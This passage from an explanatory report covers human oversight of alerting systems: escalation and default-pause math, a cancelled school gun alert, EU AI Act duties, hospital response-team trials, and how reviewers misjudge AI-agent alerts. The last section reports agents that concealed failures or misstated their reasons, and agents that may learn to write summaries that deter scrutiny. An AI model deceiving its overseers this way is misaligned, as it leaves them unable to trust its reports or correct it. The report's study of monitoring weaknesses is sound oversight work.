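The escalation ladder covers for people who do not answer. If each of three people misses one page in ten, and their reasons are unrelated, all three will miss the same page once in 1,000 times. In practice the reasons are often related, as when the paging service is down. If that happens 1% of the time, the chance that nobody answers rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%. A fourth person on the same service would barely reduce that risk, but an independent channel, such as an automated phone call through another provider, would remove most of it. Adding people also adds delay, and in the critical row of the table, the manager first hears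 of the problem after ten minutes.

The company can test the whole alert path by sending unannounced test alerts through it at night and on public holidays as well as during office hours. Some tests should also run under heavy load, which is when Knight's risk screen fell behind. A test should count as passed only when a person acknowledges the alert. Knight's emails were delivered, so they would have passed a test that checked only for delivery. Even after a year of weekly tests without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

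If a monitor crashes between test alerts, its silence looks the same as a day with nothing to report. Engineers therefore have monitors send a regular signal that they are running, and treat a missing signal as an alert.

### If nobody answers

At the end of the ladder, the software must either let the flagged activity continue or pause it. Continuing is cheaper when the alert is false, and pausing is cheaper when it is real and serious. If *q* is the share of unanswered alerts that are real, *H* the harm a real case does while it waits for review, and *C* the cost of pausing harmless work, then pausing is the better default when

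*q* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *C*.

The company from the first section receives 216 alerts a day, 16 of them real. There are 12.5 false alerts for every real one, so pausing is worthwhile when a real case costs more than 12.5 times as much as an unnecessary pause. If people miss 5% of the alerts, about ten false alerts and 0.8 real ones go unanswered each day. Assuming that pausing a harmless session costs $50 and that a pause prevents all the harm in a real case, the daily costs are as follows.

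| Harm from one real case left running | Daily cost of continuing | Daily cost of pausing |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $160 | $500 |
| $625 | $500 | $500 |
| $10,000 | $8,000 | $500 |

A company can therefore let minor cases continue and pause those that could do serious damage, even though most of its alerts are false. It should set the default separately for each kind of activity, because averaging across them hides the rare case that costs millions. At Knight, each minute of continued trading cost about $10 million. Disconnecting the system, which handled about 1% of trading in listed US shares, would have delayed customer orders and lost the company business.

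The calculation assumes that pausing is safe, which is reasonable for an agent writing code but not for software that controls a moving vehicle, where an abrupt stop can cause an accident. Pausing by default also lets outsiders halt the company's work if they can provoke alerts. Either default does less harm when people answer more of the alerts, so the choice between them matters most at night and in thinly staffed teams.

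### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

The system that delivers alerts must also notify every recipient when an alert is over. Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, software that searches camera footage for guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, it flagged a 16-year-old student who was holding a bag of crisps outside Kenwood High School.

CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school* reports that Omnilert's own staff checked the image and forwarded it within seconds. The rest of the timeline comes from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025):

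| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert. |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police representative review the alert and cancel it. |
| 7:17 pm | The school's principal reports the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local police station because it is after hours. |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. |

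The reviewers reached the right answer in about two minutes. But police with guns drawn surrounded a group of students and detained four of them, according to CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*.

Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police, according to the Baltimore Banner. The principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image. The inspectors noted that someone doing this on a phone could miss the text message announcing the cancellation. The principal reported noticing that message only after speaking to police, who had already cleared the school grounds.

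The four students give a different account in a lawsuit filed on 17 November 2026. They allege that the principal opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation notice went out, and sent the school's officer a screenshot, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*. Their lawyer said the principal had overridden the cancellation, according to WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police*. No court has ruled on these claims. Whether the principal missed the notice or disregarded it, nothing in the procedure prevented a cancelled alert from bringing armed police to the school.

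Part of the problem was that the principal's role was unclear. The school system maintains that only its safety department decides whether to call the police, and that principals receive alerts merely "for awareness purposes". But WYPR's *Baltimore County schools roll out new gun detection system this week* (2023) reported that when the county introduced the software, its head of school safety said alerts would go to administrators, school officers and the police, and stressed that "seconds matter". A principal who receives a picture of an apparent gun is likely to act on it. The district told investigators that it had trained principals in person, but provided no attendance records to confirm this.

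The cancellation also changed only the alert's status in Omnilert. The principal contacted the police station through the school's officer, and police set out in response to what had become a report of an armed person. The inspector general warned in a report that the school system loses control of an alert once the police are involved, according to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

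The inspectors recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, training school and police staff twice a year, and having everyone use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that they all see alerts in the same format. Reducing the number of recipients makes sense, because fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required police. Alerts almost always interrupt most recipients without requiring them to act, and each extra recipient is another person who may act on an outdated message.

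In a statement about the lawsuit, Omnilert argues that "a canceled alert must stay canceled". This would be dangerous as an absolute rule, because a principal at the scene might see a gun that the reviewers missed. The district now tells administrators to contact its safety or schools director if they are concerned. If the danger seems immediate, the principal could call the police at once and have a colleague check with the safety office, which could then update the officers on their way. On 20 October, there were six minutes to make that call.

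### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires some organisations to assign people to oversee high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring. The oversight duties fall partly on the provider, which develops the system, and partly on the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. To the extent appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to oversee it must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

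Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay. These duties are separate from an individual's right to contest a decision.

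They do not yet apply. The high-risk rules were due to start taking effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts.

The closest American text is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. Its provision Manage 2.4 calls for organisations to have working mechanisms to override, disengage or deactivate AI systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use, and to assign responsibility for doing so.

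Neither text states which hours staff must cover or how quickly they must answer an alert. Only the AI Act sets a minimum number of people, and only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. For other high-risk systems, a company could assign one well-trained person who works office hours and argue that this was proportionate. The Act also leaves it unclear whether a warning in an unread mailbox gives a deployer "reason to consider" that its system is dangerous. If an unread warning does not count, a company that reads its alerts has to suspend a dangerous system sooner than one that ignores them.

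Regulators can still enforce a rule with general wording. The rule that Knight broke required only that a broker's controls be "reasonably designed" to manage its risks, yet the SEC held the firm responsible for failing to monitor the emails and write the guidance. Regulators could interpret "necessary authority" and "necessary support" in the same way after a serious AI incident. Until they do, or until official guidance sets figures, each organisation has to choose its own response times and staffing. Hospital trials of teams assigned to answer alerts offer some evidence for that choice.

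## What hospital studies show about alerts and response teams

Many hospitals use software that predicts which patients are about to get worse or detects that an organ has begun to fail. Some hospitals send the alerts to whoever is treating the patient, while others assign staff to answer them. Researchers have compared deaths under each arrangement with deaths under ordinary care, and their studies are a rare test of whether assigning staff makes alerts more useful. These alerts concern sick patients rather than misbehaving AI systems, but the response chain is similar.

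Hospitals had response teams before they had predictive software. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* divides a hospital's rapid response system into two parts. The first monitors vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, and the second is a team trained in critical illness that comes when called. Most failures occur in the first part because it depends on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm, a weakness that automated alerts address.

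### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, began testing its alerts at two of them in 2013, using a dashboard that showed patients' risk scores to clinicians. For the other 19, Kaiser hid the scores from hospital staff to limit alert fatigue and had specially trained nurses monitor the scores remotely. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how this worked and what happened to the patients.

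Every hour, the software estimated each ward patient's risk of dying or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within the next 12 hours. When the risk reached 8%, a remote nurse read the patient's record and contacted a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. That nurse assessed the patient and called the patient's doctor. The doctor could request an urgent palliative care consultation or start a rescue protocol, which might include a move to intensive care. The remote nurse then followed the case to make sure staff met the programme's standards. The rapid-response nurses were on duty around the clock and had no regular patients.

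The software raised one new alert a day for every 35 patients, so a hospital with 350 ward patients would get about ten a day. Of every 100 patients at the 8% risk threshold, 92 will not deteriorate in the next 12 hours, which explains why Kaiser wanted someone to screen the alerts before they reached a busy ward. Recall was 49%, so about half of the patients who deteriorated had no alert beforehand.

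Kaiser introduced the programme hospital by hospital between August 2016 and January 2019. Escobar and colleagues compared all patients whose scores reached the threshold at hospitals already running the programme with those at hospitals still waiting for it, where nobody received an alert. The first group had 15,487 hospital stays and the second had 28,462, including stays from the year before the first hospital started.

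Within 30 days of reaching the threshold, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjusting for age, severity of illness, hospital and general trends over time, the researchers estimated that the risk of death was 16% lower with the programme (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). They also estimated that the programme avoided 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible patients (interval 1.2 to 4.8). If the programme caused all of the adjusted difference of 3.8 percentage points, it avoided one death for every 26 patients who triggered an alert.

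Whether it did is uncertain. Kaiser's managers chose most of the starting dates for practical reasons, and only the order of the first three hospitals was random. The staggered start offers some protection, because a general improvement in care during 2017, for example, would also have reached the hospitals that were still waiting. But although patients apparently survived more often, Escobar and colleagues found no clinically significant differences in how often staff measured vital signs or in the treatments they gave. They accept that a broader change in the hospitals' culture could be responsible for the improvement.

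Among patients who never triggered an alert, the risk of death hardly changed when the programme started (relative risk 0.97, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.02). The researchers made this comparison to see whether the extra attention to flagged patients harmed others, and found no sign that it did. The result is also evidence against a general improvement in care, which should have helped these patients too. It doesn't rule one out, since a new habit of watching for deterioration would mainly help patients sick enough to trigger an alert.

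A smaller British study found a clearer link between alerts and treatment. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) examined software that sent abnormal vital signs to a rapid response team covering two ward areas. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, and more of them led to fluids, antibiotics or drugs that open the airways. Deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients (8.1%) to 147 among 2,263 (6.5%). The study compared one period with an earlier one on the same wards, so a milder winter or a change of staff could account for some of the fall.

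### Pop-up alerts for treating clinicians

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. It causes no symptoms, and clinicians often miss it even though a routine blood test reveals it, so many health systems have adopted alerts for it. In *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury*, Wilson, Martin and colleagues (2021) tested such an alert on 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island.

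The software identified the patients and randomly assigned them to alerts or usual care. In the alert group, a message popped up whenever a clinician authorized to order treatment opened the patient's record. The clinician could agree or disagree with the diagnosis, and either response silenced the message for that clinician for 48 hours. The message also linked to a list of low-risk tests. It recommended no treatment, and the researchers' training sessions did not suggest how to care for these patients.

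The alerts made no overall difference. Within 14 days, 21.3% of the alert group and 20.9% of the usual-care group had died, needed dialysis or developed more severe kidney injury. The relative risk was 1.02 (confidence interval 0.93 to 1.13), which practically rules out the 20% reduction that the researchers considered large enough to justify interrupting clinicians.

Clinicians responded only slightly to the alerts. They ordered intravenous fluids within a day for 38.4% of the alert group and 34.8% of the others. They also recorded the diagnosis more often (70% versus 63%), but that doesn't help patients if their treatment barely changes.

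At the two non-teaching hospitals, 15.6% of the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of the usual-care group. Chance may explain part of the gap, because these hospitals contributed only 765 patients and the researchers decided to group hospitals by teaching status after seeing that results varied. Wilson and colleagues could not trace the deaths to any of the changes in care they measured. The trial had gone ahead without patients' consent partly because an alert seemed unlikely to affect their welfare. That assumption now looks unsafe, and organisations should not treat an extra alert as harmless just because people can ignore it.

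No specific clinician was responsible for answering these alerts. The system generated 226,316 of them, about 38 per patient, including those it kept hidden in the usual-care group. They involved 3,632 clinicians, each of whom could dismiss an alert and reasonably expect a colleague to manage the kidney injury. This lack of assigned responsibility is only one possible reason for the result. Wilson and colleagues point out that acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven treatment, so even a clinician who took full responsibility might not have been able to do much.

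Other studies of kidney alerts mostly agree:

- In an earlier trial that Wilson led, software paged the patient's clinician and a pharmacist. *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury* reports that it compared 1,201 patients with 1,192 receiving standard care, and that neither their treatment nor their survival improved. The odds ratio for death was 1.16, with a wide interval from 0.81 to 1.68.
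- Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, combined an alert with a bundle of recommended care in a randomised trial of 2,208 patients. Clinicians diagnosed and treated kidney injury more often, but patients did no better.
- Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, pooled 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts did not go with fewer deaths, although fewer patients progressed to more severe injury.

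The pooled result does not rule out some benefit. It also shows that alerts can change what clinicians do. With alerts, clinicians called in kidney specialists more often and prescribed fewer painkillers that can damage the kidneys.

### Expert advice that clinicians could ignore

If the pop-up failed because the recipients were busy and had no plan for treatment, adding experts should help. *Early, Individualized Recommendations for Hospitalized Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of this idea with 4,003 patients at seven hospitals. The alert went to a "kidney action team" of a physician and a pharmacist. Within an hour of detection, they added individual recommendations on tests, fluids and medicines to the patient's record.

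Patients did no better with the team's advice. Kidney injury worsened, or the patient died or needed dialysis, in 19.8% of patients whose clinicians received the advice and 18.4% of those whose clinicians did not. The confidence interval for the difference runs from a reduction of 1.1 percentage points with the advice to an increase of 3.8. Even a 1.1-point reduction would be only about 6% in relative terms.

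The trial's design helps explain why. The team wrote recommendations for every patient before the researchers randomly chose whose clinicians would see them, so the researchers could measure how much of the advice clinicians would have followed anyway. Within 24 hours, clinicians carried out 33.8% of the recommendations they received and 24.3% of those they never saw. Sending the advice led to about 690 extra actions among roughly 2,000 patients, or about one for every three patients. The trial is a weak test of whether the advice was medically sound, because so little of it changed what clinicians did. It is a much better test of how much a team can achieve when it can only write notes. A security team that is allowed to advise the operators of an AI system, but not to pause it, is in a similar position.

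*Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients* (Churpek, Fatima and colleagues, published July 2026) reports a trial that used a machine-learning score to find patients at risk of kidney injury before any blood test showed it. For half of the 180 patients, a kidney specialist consulted in person and spoke with the treating team within six hours. Kidney injury developed in 42% of these patients and 36% of the others, a difference well within the range of chance. The main measure, the peak change in a blood marker of kidney function, did not differ significantly either.

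The trial had only 180 patients, all at one Chicago hospital, so it could detect only large effects and was far too small to detect a difference in deaths (eight in one group, six in the other). The threshold for entry was also low, partly to make enrolment easier, and 91% of the patients were in the lower of two risk groups. Specialists have less harm to prevent when an alert fires for moderate risk.

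The treating teams again left much of the advice undone, fully following 48% of all recommendations, according to Pharmacy Times' *Early Nephrology Consultation Triggered by AI Fails to Prevent Acute Kidney Injury* (2026). For advice on medicines and fluids, the rate was 41% in the early-consultation group and 68% in the usual-care group, where specialists generally came only after an injury had appeared. The researchers suggest that advice seems less urgent when nobody can see the problem yet. If so, recipients of earlier warnings have more time to respond but see less reason to hurry.

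But low compliance cannot be the whole explanation. Pharmacy Times also describes BigpAK-2, a multinational randomised trial published in 2025, which used a biomarker to select patients at risk after major surgery and gave them a standard bundle of kidney care. Moderate and severe kidney injury became less common, although staff delivered the full bundle only 47% of the time. Compliance was almost the same in the Chicago trial, though the two trials may have measured it differently. The choice of patients and the treatment itself probably mattered too.

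*Machine Learning Models for Point-of-Care Diagnostics of Acute Kidney Injury* cites another favourable study, a prospective one from Korea, in which each kidney alert automatically led to a specialist consultation and patients were more likely to recover their kidney function. The newer evidence is more encouraging but doesn't overturn the earlier findings. A response can prevent kidney injury in the right patients, but bringing in an expert doesn't reliably do so.

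### Nurses as messengers at Duke

Duke University's hospital in North Carolina ran into the problem of ignored advice in its daily work. Its Sepsis Watch software uses deep learning to estimate which emergency patients are developing sepsis, a deadly complication of infection that doctors can treat but often struggle to recognise early. The project began in 2016 with a team of statisticians, data scientists, engineers and clinicians, according to Sendak, a physician at Duke's innovation institute. Duke assigned rapid-response nurses to monitor the risk scores and pass warnings to the doctors.

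This formally settled who was responsible for the alerts, but the nurses also took on work that nobody had planned. Elish and Watkins call it repair work in *Repairing Innovation*, their account of how staff put the system into use. A nurse had to tell a higher-ranking doctor that the software had flagged one of the doctor's patients as in danger. The nurses worked out how to present the scores so that doctors would listen, and managed the irritation this sometimes caused. PS News (2023) identifies the challenge to the established relationship between doctors and nurses as a major issue in the two-year study.

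The nurses also had to justify predictions they could not explain. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that doctors were sometimes indifferent or suspicious. When they asked why a patient needed attention, the nurse Dina Sarro recalled, "I wouldn’t have a good answer because it’s based on an algorithm." She and her colleagues developed new routines that made the warnings more acceptable. They also used what they knew about the team's schedules, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, a discussion that included Sarro.

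Elish and Watkins's research shows that the time needed to read an alert is a poor guide to the work it creates. Persuading someone else to act may take longer than judging the case, and managers may not notice that work because it isn't logged. The research doesn't establish whether the system saved lives, because it examined how people made the system work. Kaiser's hospitals had an advantage because they trained staff in a common procedure before the alerts began. A nurse who calls a doctor under an agreed procedure has less persuading to do than one who has to justify each call.

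### Prompt and late answers to sepsis alerts

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), another sepsis alert, monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Researchers studied 6,877 patients with sepsis whom it identified before they received antibiotics. Patients whose alerts were confirmed by a clinician within three hours were less likely to die in hospital than the others in this group, after adjustment for how they presented and how ill they were.

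It is medically plausible that answering sepsis alerts faster saves lives, since early treatment improves the outcome, but this comparison doesn't prove it. Every patient had an alert, and clinicians decided which ones to answer promptly, so the patients they answered quickly may have differed from the rest. Suppose that among 1,000 patients, half have obvious sepsis and half have confusing symptoms. Clinicians confirm 80% of the obvious cases within three hours but only 40% of the confusing ones. If the confusing cases are twice as deadly and the speed of the answer makes no difference to anyone, patients confirmed within three hours will still have a lower death rate than the others.

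| | Confirmed within three hours | Confirmed later or never |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious cases (10% die) | 400 patients, 40 deaths | 100 patients, 10 deaths |
| Confusing cases (20% die) | 200 patients, 40 deaths | 300 patients, 60 deaths |
| All cases | 600 patients, 80 deaths (13.3%) | 400 patients, 70 deaths (17.5%) |

Patients whose alerts are answered promptly die 24% less often, even though the prompt answer did not help them. Statistical adjustment removes this bias only if the hospital's records capture what made a case confusing. Bias can also make prompt answers seem less useful than they are, if clinicians rush to the patients who look closest to death.

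Staffing creates a similar difficulty. A ward with enough nurses will answer alerts quickly and also give better care in other ways, so the quick answers may not be why its patients do better. Similarly, if a company finds that quickly answered alerts end in less damage, the reason may be that staff answer the easy ones quickly.

### How much credit the teams deserve

Some of the best results come from programmes with assigned staff, as the comparison below shows, but so do some of the disappointing ones.

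| Study | Who received the alert | What they could do | Random assignment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escobar and colleagues | Remote nurses, who contacted a rapid-response nurse | Assess the patient, call the doctor, follow up | No | Risk of death 16% lower |
| Subbe and colleagues | Rapid response team | Respond to the patient directly | No | Deaths fell from 8.1% to 6.5% |
| Wilson and colleagues | Any clinician opening the record | Order tests or treatment | Yes | No overall benefit, more deaths at two hospitals |
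| Aklilu and colleagues | Physician and pharmacist | Write advice in the record | Yes | No significant difference |
| Churpek and colleagues | Research staff, who arranged a kidney specialist | Advise the treating team in person | Yes | No significant difference |

Neither of the two favourable studies used random assignment. Promising results often shrink in randomised trials, so weaker study designs may explain part of the apparent advantage of response teams. Escobar and colleagues point to an earlier randomised trial, by Kollef and others, in which software sent deterioration alerts to a rapid response team. Patients left hospital sooner but were no less likely to die or need intensive care. That trial was much smaller than the Kaiser study and could have missed a real effect. A trial needs about 2,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in deaths from 20%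 to 16.8%, the size of the reduction in the Kaiser study.

The studies also covered different illnesses. The two favourable ones concerned general deterioration, which hospitals can treat with intensive care, fluids and antibiotics, while the other three concerned kidney injury, for which clinicians can do less. A fair test of response teams would keep the illness and the software the same and change only who responds to the alerts.

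A hospital study by Bedoya and others, cited by Escobar and colleagues, offers some indirect evidence that the team made the difference at Kaiser. The study looked at an automated deterioration score used without a dedicated team. Frontline nurses largely ignored the score, and neither deaths nor admissions to intensive care fell. However, the two programmes also used different prediction software.

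The effects of software and staff are hard to separate even in Kaiser's results. Each hospital that joined the programme gained predictions, remote nurses, a rapid-response nurse free of other duties and new training, all at once. The nurses might have saved as many patients by walking the wards without any software. To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare wards with the software alone, the extra staff alone, both, and neither. The Kaiser study compared only both with neither, so it is good evidence that the whole package is worth trying but doesn't show which parts are worth buying.

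### What the better programmes had in common

Kaiser's programme is the only favourable example that its researchers describe in detail, so any list of conditions for success depends heavily on it.

It had staff with time set aside for alerts, whereas the clinicians in the pop-up trial got alerts in the middle of other work. The British rapid response team also existed to deal with deteriorating patients. Reserved time is not enough, since the kidney action team had it too, along with expertise and a one-hour limit. But without it, recipients have to choose between an alert and whatever they are already doing.

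Kaiser's response also continued after the first message. A nurse went to the patient, the doctor had a protocol to follow, and the remote nurse later checked that staff had kept to the programme's standards. In the Aklilu trial, the intervention was a note that clinicians could read without acting on it. The follow-up is a more likely explanation for the contrast than formal authority, because Kaiser's nurses could not order a doctor to move a patient to intensive care either. This is a conjecture, as nobody has tested Kaiser's programme without the follow-up.

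The warning also came early enough for an effective response. Twelve hours was enough time for three people to pass a case along, but an AI agent may do its damage much faster. However, a company may have a more dependable remedy than kidney doctors do, because stopping an agent prevents further harm from that agent if the stop works and reaches every copy.

Kaiser could afford its arrangement because one group of remote nurses served 21 hospitals. Escobar and colleagues doubt that many other hospitals could do the same. A company with only a few AI agents also lacks that scale, and might share a monitoring service with other companies or train its existing on-call staff.

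Companies could also use the hospitals' research methods, though few seem to have done so. A company introducing a response team can start it in one department at a time, in random order, and compare the departments that have it with those still waiting. It can randomly assign moderately serious alerts to the new team or to the engineers who run the agent, and measure how long each group takes to act and how much damage occurs in the meantime. It could even withhold a random share of minor alerts from staff, as the kidney trials did, to learn how often they would have noticed the problem on their own.

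## How reviewers judge alerts, and where they err

A team with time set aside for alerts still has to judge them correctly. The nurses in the hospital programmes could go and look at the patient, but someone reviewing an alert about an AI agent usually has only a record of what the agent did, often with an AI judge's opinion attached. The reviewer must quickly decide whether to interrupt work that is probably harmless.

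### One review from start to finish

Suppose a company's coding agent copies a table of customer records to a storage service outside the company at 2 am. A monitor flags the copy, and the reviewer receives a severity rating, a short summary written by an AI judge, the commands the agent ran and the last part of its reasoning. The reviewer can tell from these that customer records left the network, but not whether the storage belongs to a contractor, whether the engineer who set the task wanted the copy, or whether other agents have sent data to the same place this week.

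The engineer who could settle the matter is asleep, and the agent's own explanation may be wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which agents concealed failures in their reports or gave reasons for their actions that were not the real ones. Records of an agent's work are also long and dense, and a reviewer may not be able to tell from them why the agent chose a particular tool.

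| Verdict | Grounds in this case | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm | A work ticket asks for the copy, and the storage belongs to a known contractor. | The reviewer closes the alert and records why. The agent continues, and engineers use the reason to adjust the monitor. |
| Real | The ticket asks for something else, and nobody recognises the storage. | The reviewer stops the agent, revokes its credentials, preserves the record and has colleagues look for other copies. |
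| Undecided | There is no ticket, and the engineer does not answer. | The reviewer pauses the agent and escalates. The default action applies if nobody can decide in time. |

Many alerts that reviewers call false alarms are accurate. For *99% False Positives* (2022), Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic surveyed 20 practitioners in security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's networks for attacks, and interviewed 21. The practitioners complained of very high false-positive rates but attributed most of these alarms to benign triggers, meaning real behaviour with a legitimate explanation. Reviewers must know the organisation to recognise a benign trigger, and they can easily accept a plausible explanation without checking it, as OpenAI's on-call staff may have done on 27 June when they let the hacking test continue.

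Reviewers with the same facts may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had three AI personas label 125 actions by coding agents. The "pragmatic" persona considered 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. The personas' overall agreement was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Human colleagues may agree more often, since Turan instructed the personas to have different attitudes. But if a company doesn't write down how much risk it accepts, verdicts will depend partly on which reviewer is on duty.

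### What each mistake costs

Reviewers hear far more about their needless stops than about their wrong dismissals. The owner of harmless work usually complains when a reviewer stops it, and the reviewer can then restart it. If a reviewer dismisses a real alert, the harm continues, and people may never trace it back to the dismissal. This imbalance encourages reviewers to dismiss alerts even where a wrong dismissal does much more harm than a needless stop.

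Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *D* the cost of wrongly dismissing it and *A* the cost of wrongly acting on it. Acting is cheaper on average when *p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *A*, which is the same as

*q* > *C* / (*C* + *H*).

If a needless pause costs $50 and a missed case costs $10,000, the reviewer should pause the agent whenever the chance that the alert is real exceeds 0.5%. At the imaginary company in the first section, 7.4% of alerts are real, so the reviewer starts with a reason to pause the agent and needs good evidence to leave it running.

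There are 16 real alerts for every 200 false ones, and a reviewer is justified in dismissing an alert only if the odds that it is real are 1 to 200 or lower. To dismiss one, the reviewer therefore needs evidence at least 16 times as likely to turn up when the alert is false as when it is real. A ticket requesting that exact copy would probably be enough, but the agent's assurance that it had permission would not, because a misbehaving agent might write the same thing.

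Security teams face the same imbalance. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reports that alert filters in live use are typically allowed to suppress fewer than 2% of real threats. Turan treated letting through the most dangerous actions as 50 times worse than a needless escalation. On a deliberately difficult set of actions, the best policy for the AI guard under that weighting was to send almost everything to a person. That policy is sensible only if the person keeps reading just as carefully after many requests.

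### Alert fatigue

The longest record of people ignoring alerts comes from prescribing software, which warns clinicians about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations of drugs. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts. But an override may be correct, for example when the patient has taken the combination safely for years. Nanji and colleagues (2014) studied about 157,000 alerts in outpatient care. Clinicians overrode 53% of them, and the researchers judged about half of the overrides they examined to be appropriate. A high override rate can therefore mean inattentive clinicians, poor alerts or both.

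Ancker and colleagues (2017) looked for the causes of alert fatigue in the records of 112 primary care clinicians. Clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during a patient's visit. They also accepted fewer when more of them were repeats about the same patient. Total workload made no apparent difference, and newly introduced reminders did not lose their effect over time. The study was observational, but it suggests that removing repeats may help more than reducing a reviewer's other work.

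Security analysts see even fewer real cases. Ndichu and colleagues cite measurements from one large operations centre, where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to real attacks, so an analyst who closed every alert unread would be right about 9,999 times out of 10,000. Analysts in this position use rules to suppress whole categories of alert, skim for high severity ratings, or rely on the ratings without checking them. These habits make the queue manageable, but attackers who understand them can keep their activity in the categories that nobody reads.

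### Missing rare cases

People also miss rare things when they are looking for them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in 100 did.

In experiments from 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that volunteers could still distinguish targets from clutter but had become less willing to report them. A 2013 study by Wolfe and others found the same effect in newly trained airport screeners. Haste may explain some of the misses. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that the effect largely disappeared when volunteers could correct their previous answer, which is a reason to let reviewers easily reopen an alert they have just closed.

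Reading an agent's record differs from searching a picture, so the 30% may not carry over. If it did, checks on the monitor would overstate its recall. The imaginary company's monitor misses 4 harmful sessions a day, about one in every 50,000 unflagged sessions. If people sampling the unflagged sessions overlooked 30% of the harmful ones, the company would estimate 2.8 missed sessions a day instead of 4, and put the monitor's recall at 85% instead of 80%.

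### Trusting the software's verdict

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on software's advice instead of checking other evidence. In their 2010 research review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey distinguish omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem because the software did not flag it, from commission errors, in which a person follows advice that other evidence contradicts. Experts and beginners make both kinds of error.

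In an experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), students performed a simulated flying task with gauges that were always accurate. Students without an automated aid responded correctly to 97% of events, while those with an aid responded correctly to only 59% of the events it missed. They also followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, even though the gauges contradicted them.

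Reviewers of AI alerts can make both errors. If an AI investigator labels the 2 am copy "probably authorised", the reviewer may look for a ticket that seems to fit and stop there. If the summary leaves out the destination of the data, the reviewer may not think to ask about it. More explanation does not reliably prevent these errors. Mitchell and colleagues point out that explanations can be wrong and can increase unjustified trust. They suggest that reviewers record their own view before seeing the software's recommendation. This takes longer, and there is early evidence that people dislike systems that reduce their reliance on AI, so a company might use this step only for severe alerts.

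### Approving agents' requests by routine

Claude Code's users approved 97% of its requests. Testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, which showed how much people can miss in a way the approval rate alone could not.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for other signs, such as review times that fall while the approval rate stays the same, or that do not rise when the agent's work becomes more complex. They also describe shortcuts that experienced developers take, including assuming that an agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

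Mitchell and colleagues fear that approvals given without attention could make agents worse. An agent trained to win approval may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny. This is a plausible extension of research on chatbot flattery, but they present it as a potential risk and have not demonstrated it in agents.

Asking for approval more often can also backfire. In a simulation, Turan assumed that a reviewer judges a certain number of requests perfectly, then loses 2 percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%.

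| Requests judged before fatigue begins | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

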